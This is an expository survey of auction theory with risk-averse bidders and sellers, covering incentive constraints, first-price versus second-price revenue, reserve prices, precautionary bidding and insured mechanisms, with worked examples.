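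On its own, the envelope condition rules out only small misreports of v. Maskin and Riley prove that it also rules out large ones if Q and b never fall as v rises and the marginal utility of money falls with v. With utility u(v − b), the last requirement is that u is concave.

By the envelope condition, an honest bidder's rent grows at rate Q(x)·u′(x − b(x)) as her type x rises from z to v. If type v reported z < v instead, she would get U(z) plus the integral of Q(z)·u′(x − b(z)) over the same range. Since b(x) is at least b(z), a type-x winner has no more money left under her own contract than under z's, so her marginal utility is at least as high because u is concave. Q(x) is also at least Q(z), so type v does at least as well by reporting honestly. The same argument with the inequalities reversed covers reports above v.

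When losers pay nothing, the payment equation above implies that b′ has the same sign as Q′, so it is enough to check that Q is rising, without checking b separately.

For risk-neutral bidders a rising Q was also necessary, and here it is not. Exponential utility shows this most clearly, because the two-sided inequality from the start of the derivation then reduces to

Q(z)·e^(b(z)) ≤ Q(v)·e^(b(v)) for v above z.

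So Q·e^b must never fall, and together with the envelope condition this is sufficient for truthful reporting. Q itself may fall if b rises fast enough. For example, the win probability can drop from 0.6 to 0.5 if the winner's payment rises by at least 0.182. Maskin and Riley note that the revenue-maximising Q may fall in places if the density of values declines too quickly. Any density that never declines, such as the uniform, satisfies their condition on the density, which becomes Myerson's regularity condition in the limit of risk neutrality.

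### Why the set of truthful mechanisms is not convex

Risk-neutral incentive constraints are linear in Q and the expected payment, so the set of truthful mechanisms is convex, meaning that the average of any two truthful mechanisms is also truthful. According to *Strategy-proof Selling* (2024), the seller's problem with risk-averse buyers has the same form as Myerson's except that the constraints are nonlinear. Averaging payments raises a concave utility, including the utility of lying, which the seller must keep low to deter lies. The average of two truthful mechanisms may therefore not be truthful.

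A bidder with value 1 and u(x) = √x gets expected utility 0.6 from reporting honestly under each of the payment rules below. If she lies, she wins half the time. Under one rule, the lie leaves her with 1 if she wins and 0 if she loses, and under another, with 0 if she wins and 1 if she loses. Her expected utility from lying is 0.5 under either rule, so she tells the truth. If the seller averages the payments of the two rules, lying leaves her with 0.5 for certain, which gives her utility 0.707, so she lies.

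Maskin and Riley point out that without this non-convexity, it would be trivial to show that the best auction never uses random payments, because the seller could replace each one with its certainty equivalent. They give an example in which the seller does better with a random payment. A single buyer either values the object at 1 and is risk neutral, or values it at 2 and has utility ln(1 + x). The seller offers a choice between a certain price of 2 and a gamble in which the price is 0 with probability two thirds and 3 with probability one third. The risk-neutral type accepts the gamble, which costs 1 on average. The risk-averse type takes the certain price of 2, because paying 3 would give a utility of ln 0. The seller therefore collects the buyer's full value on average, whichever type the buyer is. If the seller replaced the gamble with a certain price of 1, both types would choose that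 price. The example needs risk aversion to rise with the buyer's value, whereas people usually assume that it falls with wealth.

The non-convexity also means that a mechanism can satisfy all the first-order conditions of the seller's problem without being the best one.

### Large lies and Moore's approach

When the win probability Q falls somewhere as value rises, a bidder may not gain from reporting one step lower but still gain from reporting two steps lower. Suppose values 1, 2 and 3 have win probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8 and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the bidder is risk neutral and type 1 gets no rent. To stop each type from reporting one step lower, the seller leaves type 2 a rent of 0.5 and type 3 a rent of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. But type 3 could report 1 and get 2 × 0.5 = 1, so her rent must be at least 1, which is more than the constraints against reporting one step lower require.

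With a risk-neutral bidder, the seller could not use these probabilities because type 1 would then report 2. A high enough price after a win can deter a risk-averse type 1 from that report, so the skipped step becomes a problem. Exponential utility avoids it because the condition on Q·e^b is the same for every type who might lie. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, a bidder with a much higher value is less bothered by risk and cares more about the chance of winning. A low report with a good chance of winning may therefore tempt her even though it does not tempt the types just above the reported one.

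*Econometrica* published Moore's *Global Incentive Constraints in Auction Design* (1983) in November 1984, in the same issue as Maskin and Riley's paper. Maskin and Riley impose the local condition and need the density condition to ensure that it is enough. Moore instead writes the constraint against every lower report into the seller's problem, leaves out the constraints against higher reports, and then shows that the solution satisfies those too. This lets him drop the density condition, but he needs stronger assumptions about preferences. Maskin and Riley say that he recovers many of the same properties of the best auction, though not a rising Q.

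*Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility* (Krähmer and Strausz, 2024) studies what happens when a person can lie in only one direction. In its risk-neutral setting, a seller could use any Q by paying each type enough to be honest, since the types that a given type could imitate cannot imitate it back. But higher rents cost the seller money. The smallest rents that support a Q with dips are the same as those that support the lowest nondecreasing curve above it. The three-value example suggests this, since type 3's rent is 1 whether type 2 wins with probability 0.3 or 0.5. With private values, the seller therefore gains nothing from the dip, and her best choice satisfies the ignored half of the constraints anyway.

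Moore's result covers one risk-averse bidder with finitely many values. With several bidders, the seller must also choose win probabilities that are possible with only one object to sell. Maskin and Riley give a simple test, which is that bidders with values above any level y cannot win more often than the highest value exceeds y. They prove that passing it is enough only when Q never falls. In *On the sufficiency of unidirectional incentive compatibility in auctions*, Yoon (2026) settles the case of many risk-neutral bidders by using linear programming to show that the seller earns no more when bidders can only underbid than when they can also overbid.

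Moore later used the method outside auctions. In *Monopoly Provision of Quality and Warranties*, Moore and Matthews (1987) study a monopolist who sells goods of varying quality with varying warranties. The local approach fails outright in this setting. More eager buyers pay higher prices and bring the monopolist more profit, but they may get lower quality or a weaker warranty. Under constant absolute risk aversion, quality rises with eagerness again.

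## First-price and second-price auctions with risk-averse bidders

Risk aversion (concave utility) raises bids in a first-price auction and leaves bids in a second-price auction unchanged. The two auctions earn the same expected revenue when bidders are risk neutral, so the first-price auction earns more when they are risk averse. Unless stated otherwise, all bidders below share one utility function u and draw their values independently from one distribution F.

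### Bids in the second-price auction

In a second-price auction, a bidder who bids her value ends up with at least as much money as she would with any other bid, whatever the highest rival bid is. If her utility function u is increasing, she also gets at least as much utility in every case, and therefore at least as much expected utility, whatever she believes about her rivals. The curvature of u would matter only if we had to weigh a gain in one case against a loss in another, which this argument doesn't require.

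Risk-averse bidders therefore bid their values, and the seller earns exactly what she would earn from risk-neutral bidders.

Maskin and Riley prove that bidding one's value is the only symmetric equilibrium of the second-price auction. With two bidders, there are also asymmetric equilibria. If one always bids 1 and the other always bids 0, neither gains by changing her bid, and the first wins the object and pays nothing. But the second bidder gives up a possible gain if there is any chance that her rival bids less than 1, so the comparisons below assume that everyone bids her value.

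### Bids in the first-price auction

If all bidders use the same increasing bid function b, a bidder with value v wins when all n − 1 rivals have lower values, which happens with probability Q(v) = F(v)^(n−1). Losers pay nothing and the winner's payment depends only on her own value, so the payment equation that follows from the envelope condition gives the equilibrium bid:

b′(v) = (Q′(v)/Q(v))·u(v − b(v))/u′(v − b(v)).

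Because Q rises with v, no bidder gains from a large change in her bid either.

Maskin and Riley interpret the ratio u(x)/u′(x) by considering a bidder who is sure to win and gain x. To accept a small probability p of losing the object instead, she would want a price cut of about p·u(x)/u′(x). For a 1% risk of losing when the gain is 0.20, a risk-neutral bidder wants a price cut of 0.002, while a bidder with u(x) = √x wants 0.004.

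The ratio u(x)/u′(x) starts from zero and has slope 1 + A(x)·u(x)/u′(x), where A = −u″/u′ is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. So if one utility function has a higher A everywhere, its ratio is higher for every positive gain. Riley and Samuelson use this to show that bids in a first-price auction rise uniformly as bidders become more risk averse. They explain that a slightly lower bid saves a little money if it wins but risks losing the whole gain v − b, and a risk-averse bidder gives relatively more weight to that risk.

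### A worked example

The bid equation has a simple solution when u(x) = x^r, with r between 0 and 1, and values are uniform on [0, 1]. Then u(x)/u′(x) = x/r and Q(v) = v^(n−1), so

b′(v) = (n − 1)(v − b(v))/(r·v).

Trying b(v) = kv gives k = (n − 1)(1 − k)/r, and hence

b(v) = (n − 1)v/(n − 1 + r).

Every other solution adds a multiple of v^(−(n−1)/r), which grows without bound as v approaches zero, so none of them can be an equilibrium. With r = 1 the formula gives the risk-neutral bid (n − 1)v/n. As r approaches zero, bids approach bidders' full values.

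Two bidders with square-root utility each bid 2v/3 in the first-price auction. The higher of two uniform values averages 2/3, so expected revenue is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, compared with 1/3 in the second-price auction. The first-price revenue also exceeds 5/12, the most any auction can earn from two risk-neutral bidders with the same value distribution, even though the seller sets no reserve price.

In the first-price auction, a bidder with value v gets an expected utility of v·√(v/3), or about 0.577·v^1.5. In the second-price auction, a winning bidder pays her rival's value t, so her expected utility is the integral of √(v − t) from 0 to v, or about 0.667·v^1.5. A bidder with value 0.6 in the first-price auction is therefore only as well off as a bidder with value 0.545 in the second-price auction.

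Square-root utility is an extreme case, because its marginal utility is infinite at a gain of zero. *Risk Aversion and Optimal Reserve Prices in First and Second-Price Auctions* (Hu, Matthews and Zou, 2010) gives a first-price bidding formula for constant risk aversion. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) and two bidders whose values are uniformly distributed, the formula reduces to b(v) = ln((e^v − 1)/v). Expected revenue is then 0.354, about 6% more than in the second-price auction.

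### Why the first-price auction earns more

Maskin and Riley prove that the ranking in these examples holds for every concave u and every distribution. Fix the same reserve price in both auctions and let B(v) be the average price that a bidder with value v pays when she wins the second-price auction. It is the average of the highest rival value, or of the reserve if that is higher, given that all rivals have values below v. Differentiating this average gives

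B′(v) = (Q′(v)/Q(v))·(v − B(v)).

The first-price bid satisfies the same equation with u(v − b)/u′(v − b) in place of v − B. For a strictly concave u with u(0) = 0, the average slope of u between 0 and x exceeds its slope at x, so u(x)/u′(x) > x for every positive x.

Both b and B equal the reserve price for the type whose value equals the reserve. Suppose that b(v) ≤ B(v) for some higher v. Then v − b(v) ≥ v − B(v), so b would be rising faster than B at that point. Moving down from v, b would fall further below B, and the two could not be equal at the reserve. So b(v) > B(v) for every type above the reserve. The same type wins in both auctions and pays more on average in the first-price auction, so the seller earns more in that auction.

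The theorem ranks the expected payment of every winning type, which is a stronger result than ranking average revenue. Maskin and Riley use it to show that a risk-averse seller also prefers the first-price auction. Given the winner's value v, first-price revenue is certain at b(v), while second-price revenue depends on the runner-up's value and averages B(v). A seller with a concave utility function w therefore gets expected utility of at most w(B(v)) from the second-price auction, which is less than the w(b(v)) she gets from the first-price auction.

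A risk-averse seller prefers the first-price auction even if the bidders are risk neutral. With two risk-neutral bidders whose values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], both auctions earn 1/3 on average. But the first-price revenue is half the higher value, with a standard deviation of 0.118, while the second-price revenue is the lower value, with a standard deviation of 0.236.

### Who wins

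In both auctions, bids rise with values, so whenever the object sells, the bidder with the highest value wins and no gains from trade are lost. Risk aversion changes how the seller and the winner divide those gains.

This depends on all bidders having the same utility function. Che and Gale (2006) point out that comparing revenue through each type's rents works only if the auctions allocate the object in the same way. Suppose that two bidders each expect the other's bid to be uniformly distributed between 0 and ½. A risk-neutral bidder with value 0.7 bids half her value, 0.35. A bidder with value 0.6 and square-root utility bids two thirds of her value, 0.40, and wins. In a second-price auction, the bidder with value 0.7 would win, because risk attitudes do not affect bids there.

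### Which auction bidders prefer

The seller's higher revenue in a first-price auction does not necessarily make bidders worse off, because they know what they will pay if they win. This certainty exactly offsets the higher expected price under constant absolute risk aversion, but not under decreasing absolute risk aversion.

*Comparing Auctions for Risk Averse Buyers* adds a third format, a first-price auction in which the seller announces the number of eligible bidders before bidding starts. Without the announcement, bidders do not know this number. Under decreasing absolute risk aversion, bidders rank this format between the other two. Under constant absolute risk aversion, they are indifferent among all three.

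If absolute risk aversion increases with wealth, every type strictly prefers the first-price auction, as Hu and colleagues note.

Bidders' preferences between the two auctions also depend on whether their values are independent. Values are affiliated if, roughly, a high value for one bidder makes high values for the others more likely. When values are affiliated, bidders with constant absolute risk aversion prefer the first-price auction, while those with decreasing absolute risk aversion may prefer either auction.

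*Precautionary Bidding in Auctions* (Eső and White, 2001) adds the all-pay auction to the ranking. Bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion like the all-pay auction less than the first-price auction because they must pay even when they lose.

Bidders' preferences between the two formats matter to the seller if bidders can choose not to participate. When bidders have decreasing absolute risk aversion and must pay to learn their values, the second-price auction may attract more of them. Hu and colleagues point out that this can reverse the seller's ranking of the formats. In *Competing first-price and second-price auctions*, Delnoij and De Jaegher (2018) let bidders choose between sellers who use different formats. In equilibrium, bidders randomize between sellers, with probabilities that depend on whether their absolute risk aversion is constant, decreasing or increasing.

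### Reserve prices

The proof above used the same reserve price for both auctions, but a seller can choose a different one for each. If she and the bidders were all risk neutral, she would choose the same one. Hu and colleagues show that she sets a lower reserve in the first-price auction than in the second-price auction if she or the bidders are risk averse.

Raising the reserve slightly costs the same in both auctions, because the seller loses a sale at the reserve price when the highest value lies just above the old reserve. In the second-price auction, a higher reserve raises the price when exactly one bidder has a value above it. In the first-price auction, it raises every bid, but by less for bidders with higher values. If rivals with slightly lower values bid a cent more, a bidder who matches their bids gains a cent less from winning. Her ratio u/u′, which determines how steeply her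 bid rises with her value, then falls by a cent if she is risk neutral and by more if she is risk averse. So in the first-price auction, the effect of the reserve fades faster as values rise when bidders are risk averse, and the seller has less reason to raise it.

For two uniform bidders with u(x) = x^r, write ρ for the reserve price. The equilibrium bid is

b(v) = v/(1 + r) + (r/(1 + r))·ρ·(ρ/v)^(1/r),

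and raising ρ by a small amount raises it by (ρ/v)^(1/r) times that amount. If the reserve is 0.4, a bidder with value 0.8 passes on half of an increase when she is risk neutral and a quarter when she has square-root utility.

Averaging this bid over the higher of the two values and maximising over ρ gives the following results for a risk-neutral seller:

| Bidders' utility | Bid without a reserve | Revenue without a reserve | Best reserve | Revenue with the best reserve |
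|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50v | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.417 |
| x^(2/3) | 0.60v | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.435 |
| x^(1/2) | 0.67v | 0.444 | 0.368 | 0.456 |
| x^(1/3) | 0.75v | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |

In the second-price auction, the best reserve is 0.5 and revenue is 0.417 for all four utility functions. With square-root utility, the seller therefore keeps the object with probability 0.135 in the first-price auction and 0.25 in the second-price auction. Keeping the object is wasteful because the seller has no use for it, so risk aversion makes the first-price auction more efficient.

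Riley and Samuelson had already argued in 1981 that the optimal reserve price in a first-price auction declines as bidders become more risk averse. If bidders hardly shade their bids, a reserve cannot raise the bids and only risks losing the sale. Hu and colleagues prove the decline if either the lowest risk aversion in the more risk-averse group exceeds the highest in the other group, or f/F decreases as v rises and at least one of the two groups has constant or decreasing absolute risk aversion.

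They also prove that the best reserve price always exceeds the seller's own value for the object. The last row of the table is an exception. Their proof assumes a utility function that is smooth at a gain of zero, but the risk aversion of x^(1/3) is infinite there.

The seller's own risk aversion lowers the reserve in both auctions because she is more worried about not selling. If her utility is the square root of revenue and values are uniform, her best reserve in the second-price auction solves 2ρ = 1 − ρ, so it falls from the risk-neutral value of 1/2 to 1/3. Hu and colleagues call the general proof "surprisingly intricate".

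Lower reserves also change which auction the bidders prefer. If bidders have square-root utility and the seller sets reserves of 0.368 in the first-price auction and 0.5 in the second-price auction, bidders with values between 0.368 and 0.5 prefer the first-price auction because they can win only there. Bidders with values from 0.5 to about 0.85 also prefer it, and only those with higher values still prefer the second-price auction. With constant absolute risk aversion, every type weakly prefers the first-price auction when the seller chooses both reserves.

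### Auctions with many bidders

Competition shrinks the winner's gain, and a concave function is nearly straight over a short enough range. Fibich and Gavious (2008), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Large Auctions with Risk-Averse Bidders*, calculate how fast the effect of risk aversion disappears as the number of bidders n grows. For values on [0, 1], the first-price bid is

b(v) = v − F(v)/((n − 1)f(v)) + terms of order 1/n².

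The utility function does not appear in the first two terms. It enters among the terms of order 1/n², where it raises the seller's revenue by about

A(0)/(2n²f(1)²),

with A(0) the bidders' absolute risk aversion at a gain of zero. The same order of magnitude applies to every auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the k-th highest bid, for a fixed k.

They solve the first-price auction numerically for uniform values and four utility functions. The increase in revenue over risk neutrality is:

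| Utility | A(0) | 2 bidders | 6 bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| x − x²/2 | 1 | 7.7% | 1.08% |
| ln(1 + x) | 1 | 5.25% | 0.92% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 1 | 6.2% | 0.99% |
| 1 − e^(−2x) | 2 | 12.2% | 1.89% |

With six bidders, the first three functions give nearly the same increase, even though their absolute risk aversion rises, falls and stays constant respectively. Doubling A(0) nearly doubles the increase, as the formula predicts. But for six bidders and A(0) = 1, the formula gives an increase of 0.014, about twice the 0.007 in the numerical solution, because terms of order 1/n³ still matter.

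The result requires u to have a finite slope at zero. With u(x) = x^r the bid is v − rv/(n − 1 + r), so r affects the bid at order 1/n. Square-root utility raises revenue by 33% with two bidders, 9.1% with six and 2.6% with twenty. This utility function does not become nearly linear as the gain shrinks. Whether risk aversion can be ignored with six bidders therefore depends on the shape of bidders' utility for very small gains.

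Fibich and Gavious prove that in an all-pay auction, revenue from risk-averse bidders stays strictly below the risk-neutral level even as the number of bidders n goes to infinity. For uniform values and u(x) = x − x²/2, revenue approaches about 0.74, compared with 1 under risk neutrality. An all-pay bidder who loses still pays her bid, so her risk does not shrink as rivals join. With few bidders, however, the same utility function raises all-pay revenue above the risk-neutral level. An auction's revenue converges to the risk-neutral limit if the winner's payment approaches her value uniformly across types as n grows.

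### When a higher bid is the safer one

In a familiar account of first-price bidding, a higher bid insures the bidder against losing. Pease and Whitmeyer make this precise by calling one action safer than another if anyone who prefers it, whatever her beliefs, still prefers it after becoming more risk averse. Whether an action is safer in this sense depends only on the payoffs, leaving aside states in which the two actions pay the same. In any state where the safer action is the better choice, it must pay no more than the other action pays in any state where the other is better. In any state where the safer action is the worse choice, it must pay no less than the other action pays in any state where the other is worse.

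Take a bidder with value 0.6 who chooses between bidding 0.3 and 0.4 in a first-price auction:

| Highest rival bid | Gain from bidding 0.3 | Gain from bidding 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Between 0.3 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Above 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Where the two bids lead to different results, the higher bid always earns the bidder 0.2 and the lower bid earns either 0.3 or 0, so the higher bid is safer.

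In general, the higher of two bids is safer if winning with it is never worse than losing, and if winning with the lower bid always gives the bidder a higher payoff than a win that only the higher bid would secure. Both conditions hold whenever a bidder knows what the object is worth to her and what she gets if she loses. Pease and Whitmeyer show that equilibrium bids then rise with risk aversion, even if bidders' values are correlated and different types get different payoffs from losing.

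Risk aversion lowers bids in a second-price auction when the bidder does not know exactly what the object is worth to her. An antique may turn out to be damaged, for example, or a contract may cost more than planned. Two bids lead to different results only if the highest rival bid lies between them. In that case, she loses and pays nothing with the lower bid, but with the higher bid she wins an object that may be worth less than its price. The lower bid is therefore safer, which makes it more attractive to a risk-averse bidder.

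For example, an object may be equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 1.1 to a bidder. A risk-neutral bidder bids the average, 0.8. A bidder with utility u(x) = 1 − e^(−x) bids 0.756, and one with u(x) = 1 − e^(−2x), who is twice as risk averse, bids 0.715. Pease and Whitmeyer extend the result to auctions of several identical units in which each bidder wants one unit and all winners pay the highest losing bid.

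In a first-price auction, uncertainty about the object's value can make it impossible to rank bids by how safe they are. If the object may turn out to be worth less than the bid, a win gained by bidding higher can leave the bidder worse off than losing, so a higher bid no longer simply insures her against losing.

### Precautionary bidding

Eső and White find that bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion are better off bidding for a risky object than for a safe one of the same average value, because the risk lowers everyone's bids by more than the winner's risk premium.

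In a second-price auction, suppose the object is worth v + z, where z is random with mean zero and independent of the bidders' information. A bidder bids v − π, the price at which she is indifferent between winning and losing, where π solves E[u(π + z)] = 0. The amount π is the compensation she needs for the risk when she has no other gain. When she wins, she usually pays less than her bid, and under decreasing absolute risk aversion this extra gain makes the same risk bother her less.

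Suppose u(x) = ln(1 + x) and z is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal chance. Then π = 0.044, so a bidder whose object is worth 0.8 on average bids 0.756, and a rival with an average of 0.4 bids 0.356. The winner gains either 0.144 or 0.744, so her expected utility is 0.345. If the objects were safe, she would pay 0.4 and gain 0.4, for a utility of 0.336. With constant absolute risk aversion, the two utilities would be equal.

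In the first-price auction, uncertainty about the winner's gain raises the expected marginal utility of money if u′ is convex, as it is under decreasing absolute risk aversion. An extra dollar kept after winning is then worth more relative to a better chance of winning, so bidders shade their bids more. Eső and White call this precautionary bidding, by analogy with people who save more when their future income is uncertain. Bearing this risk may also make bidders more averse to the risk of losing the auction, which would raise bids, but Eső and White show that the precautionary effect dominates. In their numerical examples, it lowers first-price bids by as much as 10 to 15% beyond the compensation for the risk itself.

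A seller who faces such bidders gains by removing the risk, for example by guaranteeing the object's quality. If the number of bidders is not fixed, risky objects may attract more of them. Eső and White suggest that this partly explains the popularity of online auctions in which people buy unseen goods from strangers.

Uncertainty of this kind does not change the revenue ranking. Define û(x) = E[u(x + π + z)], which is concave and has û(0) = 0. Bidding for the risky object is then the same as bidding for a safe object worth v − π with utility û, so the proof above applies and the first-price auction still earns more. If u has decreasing absolute risk aversion, so does û, and bidders with such preferences still prefer the second-price auction. However, risk aversion now lowers second-price bids, which it does not affect when the object is safe.

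The revenue ranking can reverse when values are not private. Murto and Välimäki (2015), in *Large common value auctions with risk averse bidders*, study large auctions in which the object is worth the same to every bidder, but each has only partial information about its worth. With constant absolute risk aversion, the second-price auction earns significantly more than the first-price auction. Their numerical results suggest the same ranking for other utility functions, though they also give counterexamples.

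## Removing bidders' risk without changing who wins

A direct mechanism written for risk-neutral bidders can fail with risk-averse ones. Under the halving rule, for instance, a bidder with value 0.6 and u(x) = √x reports 0.8. *Mechanisms for Risk Averse Agents, Without Loss* (Dughmi and Peres, 2012) shows that the seller can always repair such a mechanism by changing only the payments. The same reports lead to the same winner, and each bidder pays the same on average. The seller does not need to know u, as long as u is concave and never decreases.

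### Insurance from the seller

Dughmi and Peres explain the idea using a bank. Suppose a bidder faces a random gain x. A risk-neutral bank could offer her a contract that pays E[x] − x, so that she receives money when her gain is below average and pays when it is above. The bank breaks even on average, and the bidder ends up with E[x] for certain. The seller can take the bank's place because she sees both the report and the outcome.

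Start from a mechanism that is truthful for risk-neutral bidders, and let G(z) be the average gain of an honest bidder with value z. Under the new rule, a bidder who reports z pays z − G(z) if she wins and receives G(z) if she loses. An honest bidder therefore ends up with exactly G(v) either way, which is full insurance. Her average payment is

Q(v)·(v − G(v)) − (1 − Q(v))·G(v) = vQ(v) − G(v),

the same as before.

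A bidder who misreports her value gets less protection from risk, because the seller insures her as if her report were true. A bidder with value v who reports z ends up with G(z) if she loses and G(z) + v − z if she wins.

To see that honesty is best, let X be her random gain from reporting z under the old payments and Y her gain from the same report under the new ones. Then

u(G(v)) ≥ u(E[X]) = u(E[Y]) ≥ E[u(Y)].

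The leftmost term is the honest bidder's expected utility, since her gain is certain. The first inequality holds because the old mechanism was truthful for risk-neutral bidders, so G(v) ≥ E[X], and because u never decreases. The equality holds because the false report gives the same chance of winning and the same average payment under both rules. The last step holds by Jensen's inequality, since the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average.

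### Two uniform bidders

With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0, 1], a bidder with value v in the second-price auction wins with probability v and gains v²/2 on average. In the insured version, the same bidder pays v − v²/2 after winning and receives v²/2 after losing. The bidder's average net payment and the seller's expected revenue are still v²/2 and 1/3.

A bidder with value 0.6 can compare three reports:

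| Report | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Gain if she loses | Average gain | Expected utility with u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 | 0.175 | 0.414 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.424 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.145 | 0.245 | 0.175 | 0.415 |

Either lie lowers her average gain and adds risk, so risk aversion gives her more reason to be honest. Under the halving rule, it gave her a reason to lie.

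The proof uses concavity only in its last step, and without it a bidder who likes risk may do better by lying. With u(x) = x², the value-0.6 bidder gets an expected utility of 0.0324 from reporting truthfully, 0.0331 from reporting 0.5 and 0.0327 from reporting 0.7. A bidder who liked risk only slightly would still be honest here, because the lies cost her money on average.

The insured version also protects honest bidders from losses. Each one receives her average gain from the original mechanism for certain, so none loses money if that average was at least zero for every type. Interim individual rationality for risk-neutral bidders thus becomes ex post individual rationality for risk-averse ones. In Riley and Samuelson's sad-loser auction, the bidder with value 0.9 either gained 0.65 or lost 3.05. In the insured version, she pays 0.62 if she wins and receives 0.28 if she loses, so she gains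 0.28 either way. The seller's expected revenue is still 5/12.

### Risk from coins and risk from rivals

Dughmi and Peres first prove their theorem for dominant strategies. This version treats the other bidders' reports as fixed, so the only risk comes from the mechanism's own random choices. The seller averages only over those choices, so G may depend on the rivals' reports, and truthful reporting is best whatever the rivals report. A second-price auction makes no random choices, so this version leaves it unchanged, and a bidder still does not know what price she will pay.

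The Bayesian version, used in the uniform example, also averages over the rivals' values. It removes the price risk, but truthful reporting is no longer a dominant strategy. If a bidder with value 0.8 learned that her rival had reported 0.9, she would receive 0.32 by reporting truthfully and 0.396 by reporting 0.89, losing the auction either way. The seller must also know the distribution of values to calculate G, but doesn't need to know u.

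Values must also be independent, because the equality in the middle of the proof assumes that a bidder who misreports has the same beliefs about her rivals as the type she imitates. In Myerson's example with values of 10 and 100, each bidder thinks her rival probably has the same value as she does, and the seller uses bets on the rival's value to collect the entire surplus. Honest bidders gain zero on average, so in an insured version the winner would pay her reported value. A bidder with value 100 could then report 10. Her rival also reports 10 with probability 1/3, and if a coin toss breaks the tie, she wins half the time and gains 90. Her average gain is 15, whereas she would gain nothing by reporting truthfully.

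With independent values and risk-neutral bidders, the seller can implement any Q that never falls as v rises. By the Bayesian theorem, the seller can also implement every such Q when bidders have unknown concave utility. No other Q can be implemented in that case, since the bidders might be risk neutral. Exponential utility makes a falling Q possible, but only when the seller knows how risk averse the bidders are.

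### The perfect-insurance auction

Maskin and Riley had arrived at the same payments in 1984 by a different route. In their perfect-insurance auction, the highest bidder wins, and each bidder has the same marginal utility of money whether she wins or loses. With utility u(v − b), this means that v − b(v) = −a(v). A higher chance of winning is then worth nothing to her, so the left side of the equation that ties the two payment schedules together is zero. The marginal utilities on the right are equal and cancel, which leaves Q·b′ + (1 − Q)·a′ = 0. Since a = b − v, this gives b′ = 1 − Q. If the reserve price is r, a bidder with value r pays r when she wins and nothing when she loses, and therefore

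b(v) = v − ∫ᵣᵛ Q(z) dz.

The integral is the average gain of type v in a second-price auction with the same reserve, so the perfect-insurance auction is the insured second-price auction. The utility function no longer appears, so revenue is the same as with risk-neutral bidders and, by revenue equivalence, equals the second-price revenue. The first-price auction earns more than the second-price auction when bidders are risk averse, so it also earns more than the perfect-insurance auction.

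For a bidder with value 0.6 and square-root utility who faces one rival like herself, the three auctions compare as follows:

| Auction | Gain if she wins | Gain if she loses | Average payment | Expected utility | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.20 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.268 | 0.444 |
| Second-price | 0 to 0.60 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.310 | 0.333 |
| Perfect-insurance | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.424 | 0.333 |

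The bidder values the insurance highly but pays no premium for it. According to Maskin and Riley, the seller could charge one if the bidders' utilities stayed fixed, but insurance changes what a bidder can gain by imitating a lower type. With u(x) = 1 − e^(−x), a bidder with value 0.8 keeps 0.373 when she wins the first-price auction, which makes her marginal utility 0.689. In the perfect-insurance auction she keeps 0.32, and her marginal utility is 0.726. By the envelope condition, her rent therefore grows faster with her value under insurance, and this extra rent offsets the premium the seller could otherwise charge.

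This is also why the revenue-maximising auction leaves almost every bidder with some risk. However, Gershkov and colleagues find that full insurance is optimal under some preferences outside expected utility.

### Truthful in expectation or universally truthful

Computer scientists came to the question through auctions of many identical items, where the seller may be unable to compute the best allocation in a reasonable time if bidders value each quantity differently. Approximate solutions are easy to find, but they often give bidders a reason to lie about their values. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) avoids this problem with a lottery. Its mechanism picks an allocation and then, with a small probability, cancels the sale. Allocations with a simpler structure are less likely to be cancelled, which makes the best choice easy to compute.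 The expected total value comes as close to the maximum as the seller likes, and honesty maximises each bidder's average gain.

The mechanism is truthful only in expectation, so a risk-averse bidder might misreport to make a cancellation less likely. A universally truthful mechanism, which picks at random among deterministic truthful ones, avoids this problem but can do much worse. Dobzinski and Dughmi prove that, for a restricted version of the same sale, no universally truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half of the maximum total value by any fixed margin unless the bidders send an exponentially large amount of information.

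Many researchers preferred universal truthfulness because it holds whatever the bidders' attitudes to risk. Dughmi and Peres reply that it is stronger than protection against risk aversion requires, since it also covers bidders who like risk. If risk aversion is the only concern, the seller can keep the better allocation rule and insure the bidders. They conclude that studying universally truthful mechanisms as a protection against risk aversion "is no longer justified".

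Fu and colleagues criticise the same preference for a different reason. The performance guarantee of a universally truthful mechanism is relative to the best result for risk-neutral bidders. This is the wrong benchmark when bidders are risk-averse, because a different mechanism may do far better with them.

### Where the risk goes

The seller takes on the risk that the bidders shed. In the uniform example, her revenue still varies less than in the second-price auction, with a standard deviation of 0.105 compared with 0.236. But she can lose money under other distributions. If F(v) = √v, low values are common, so a bidder with a high value expects to pay a low price if she wins, and her average gain is large. When both bidders have a value of 1, the seller collects 1/3 from the winner and pays 2/3 to the loser, so she is worse off than if she had not held the auction.

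Esö and Futo (1999), in *Auction design with a risk averse seller*, solve the mirror-image problem, in which the seller is risk averse and the bidders are risk neutral. Each bidder's payment keeps the average it has in Myerson's auction but varies with the other bidders' payments so that the total never changes. Applied to the second-price auction with two uniform bidders, this could mean that a bidder with value v and a rival with value w pays

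v²/2 − w²/2 + 1/6.

Averaged over w, this payment is v²/2, and the two payments always add up to 1/3, so the bidders now carry all the risk. A bidder with value 0.6 who loses to a rival with value 0.7 pays 0.10 and gets nothing.

Sometimes nobody outside the group can absorb the risk. *Risk-minimizing GUE-implementations of truthful reporting in a Dynamic Social Choice Problem* (Csóka and Viczián, 2026) studies how a group can allocate an object among its members with payments that sum to zero. In its example, two people with uniform values allocate a calf. The classical mechanism of Arrow, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet uses the payments above without the 1/6, and the variances of the two people's net gains sum to 0.100.

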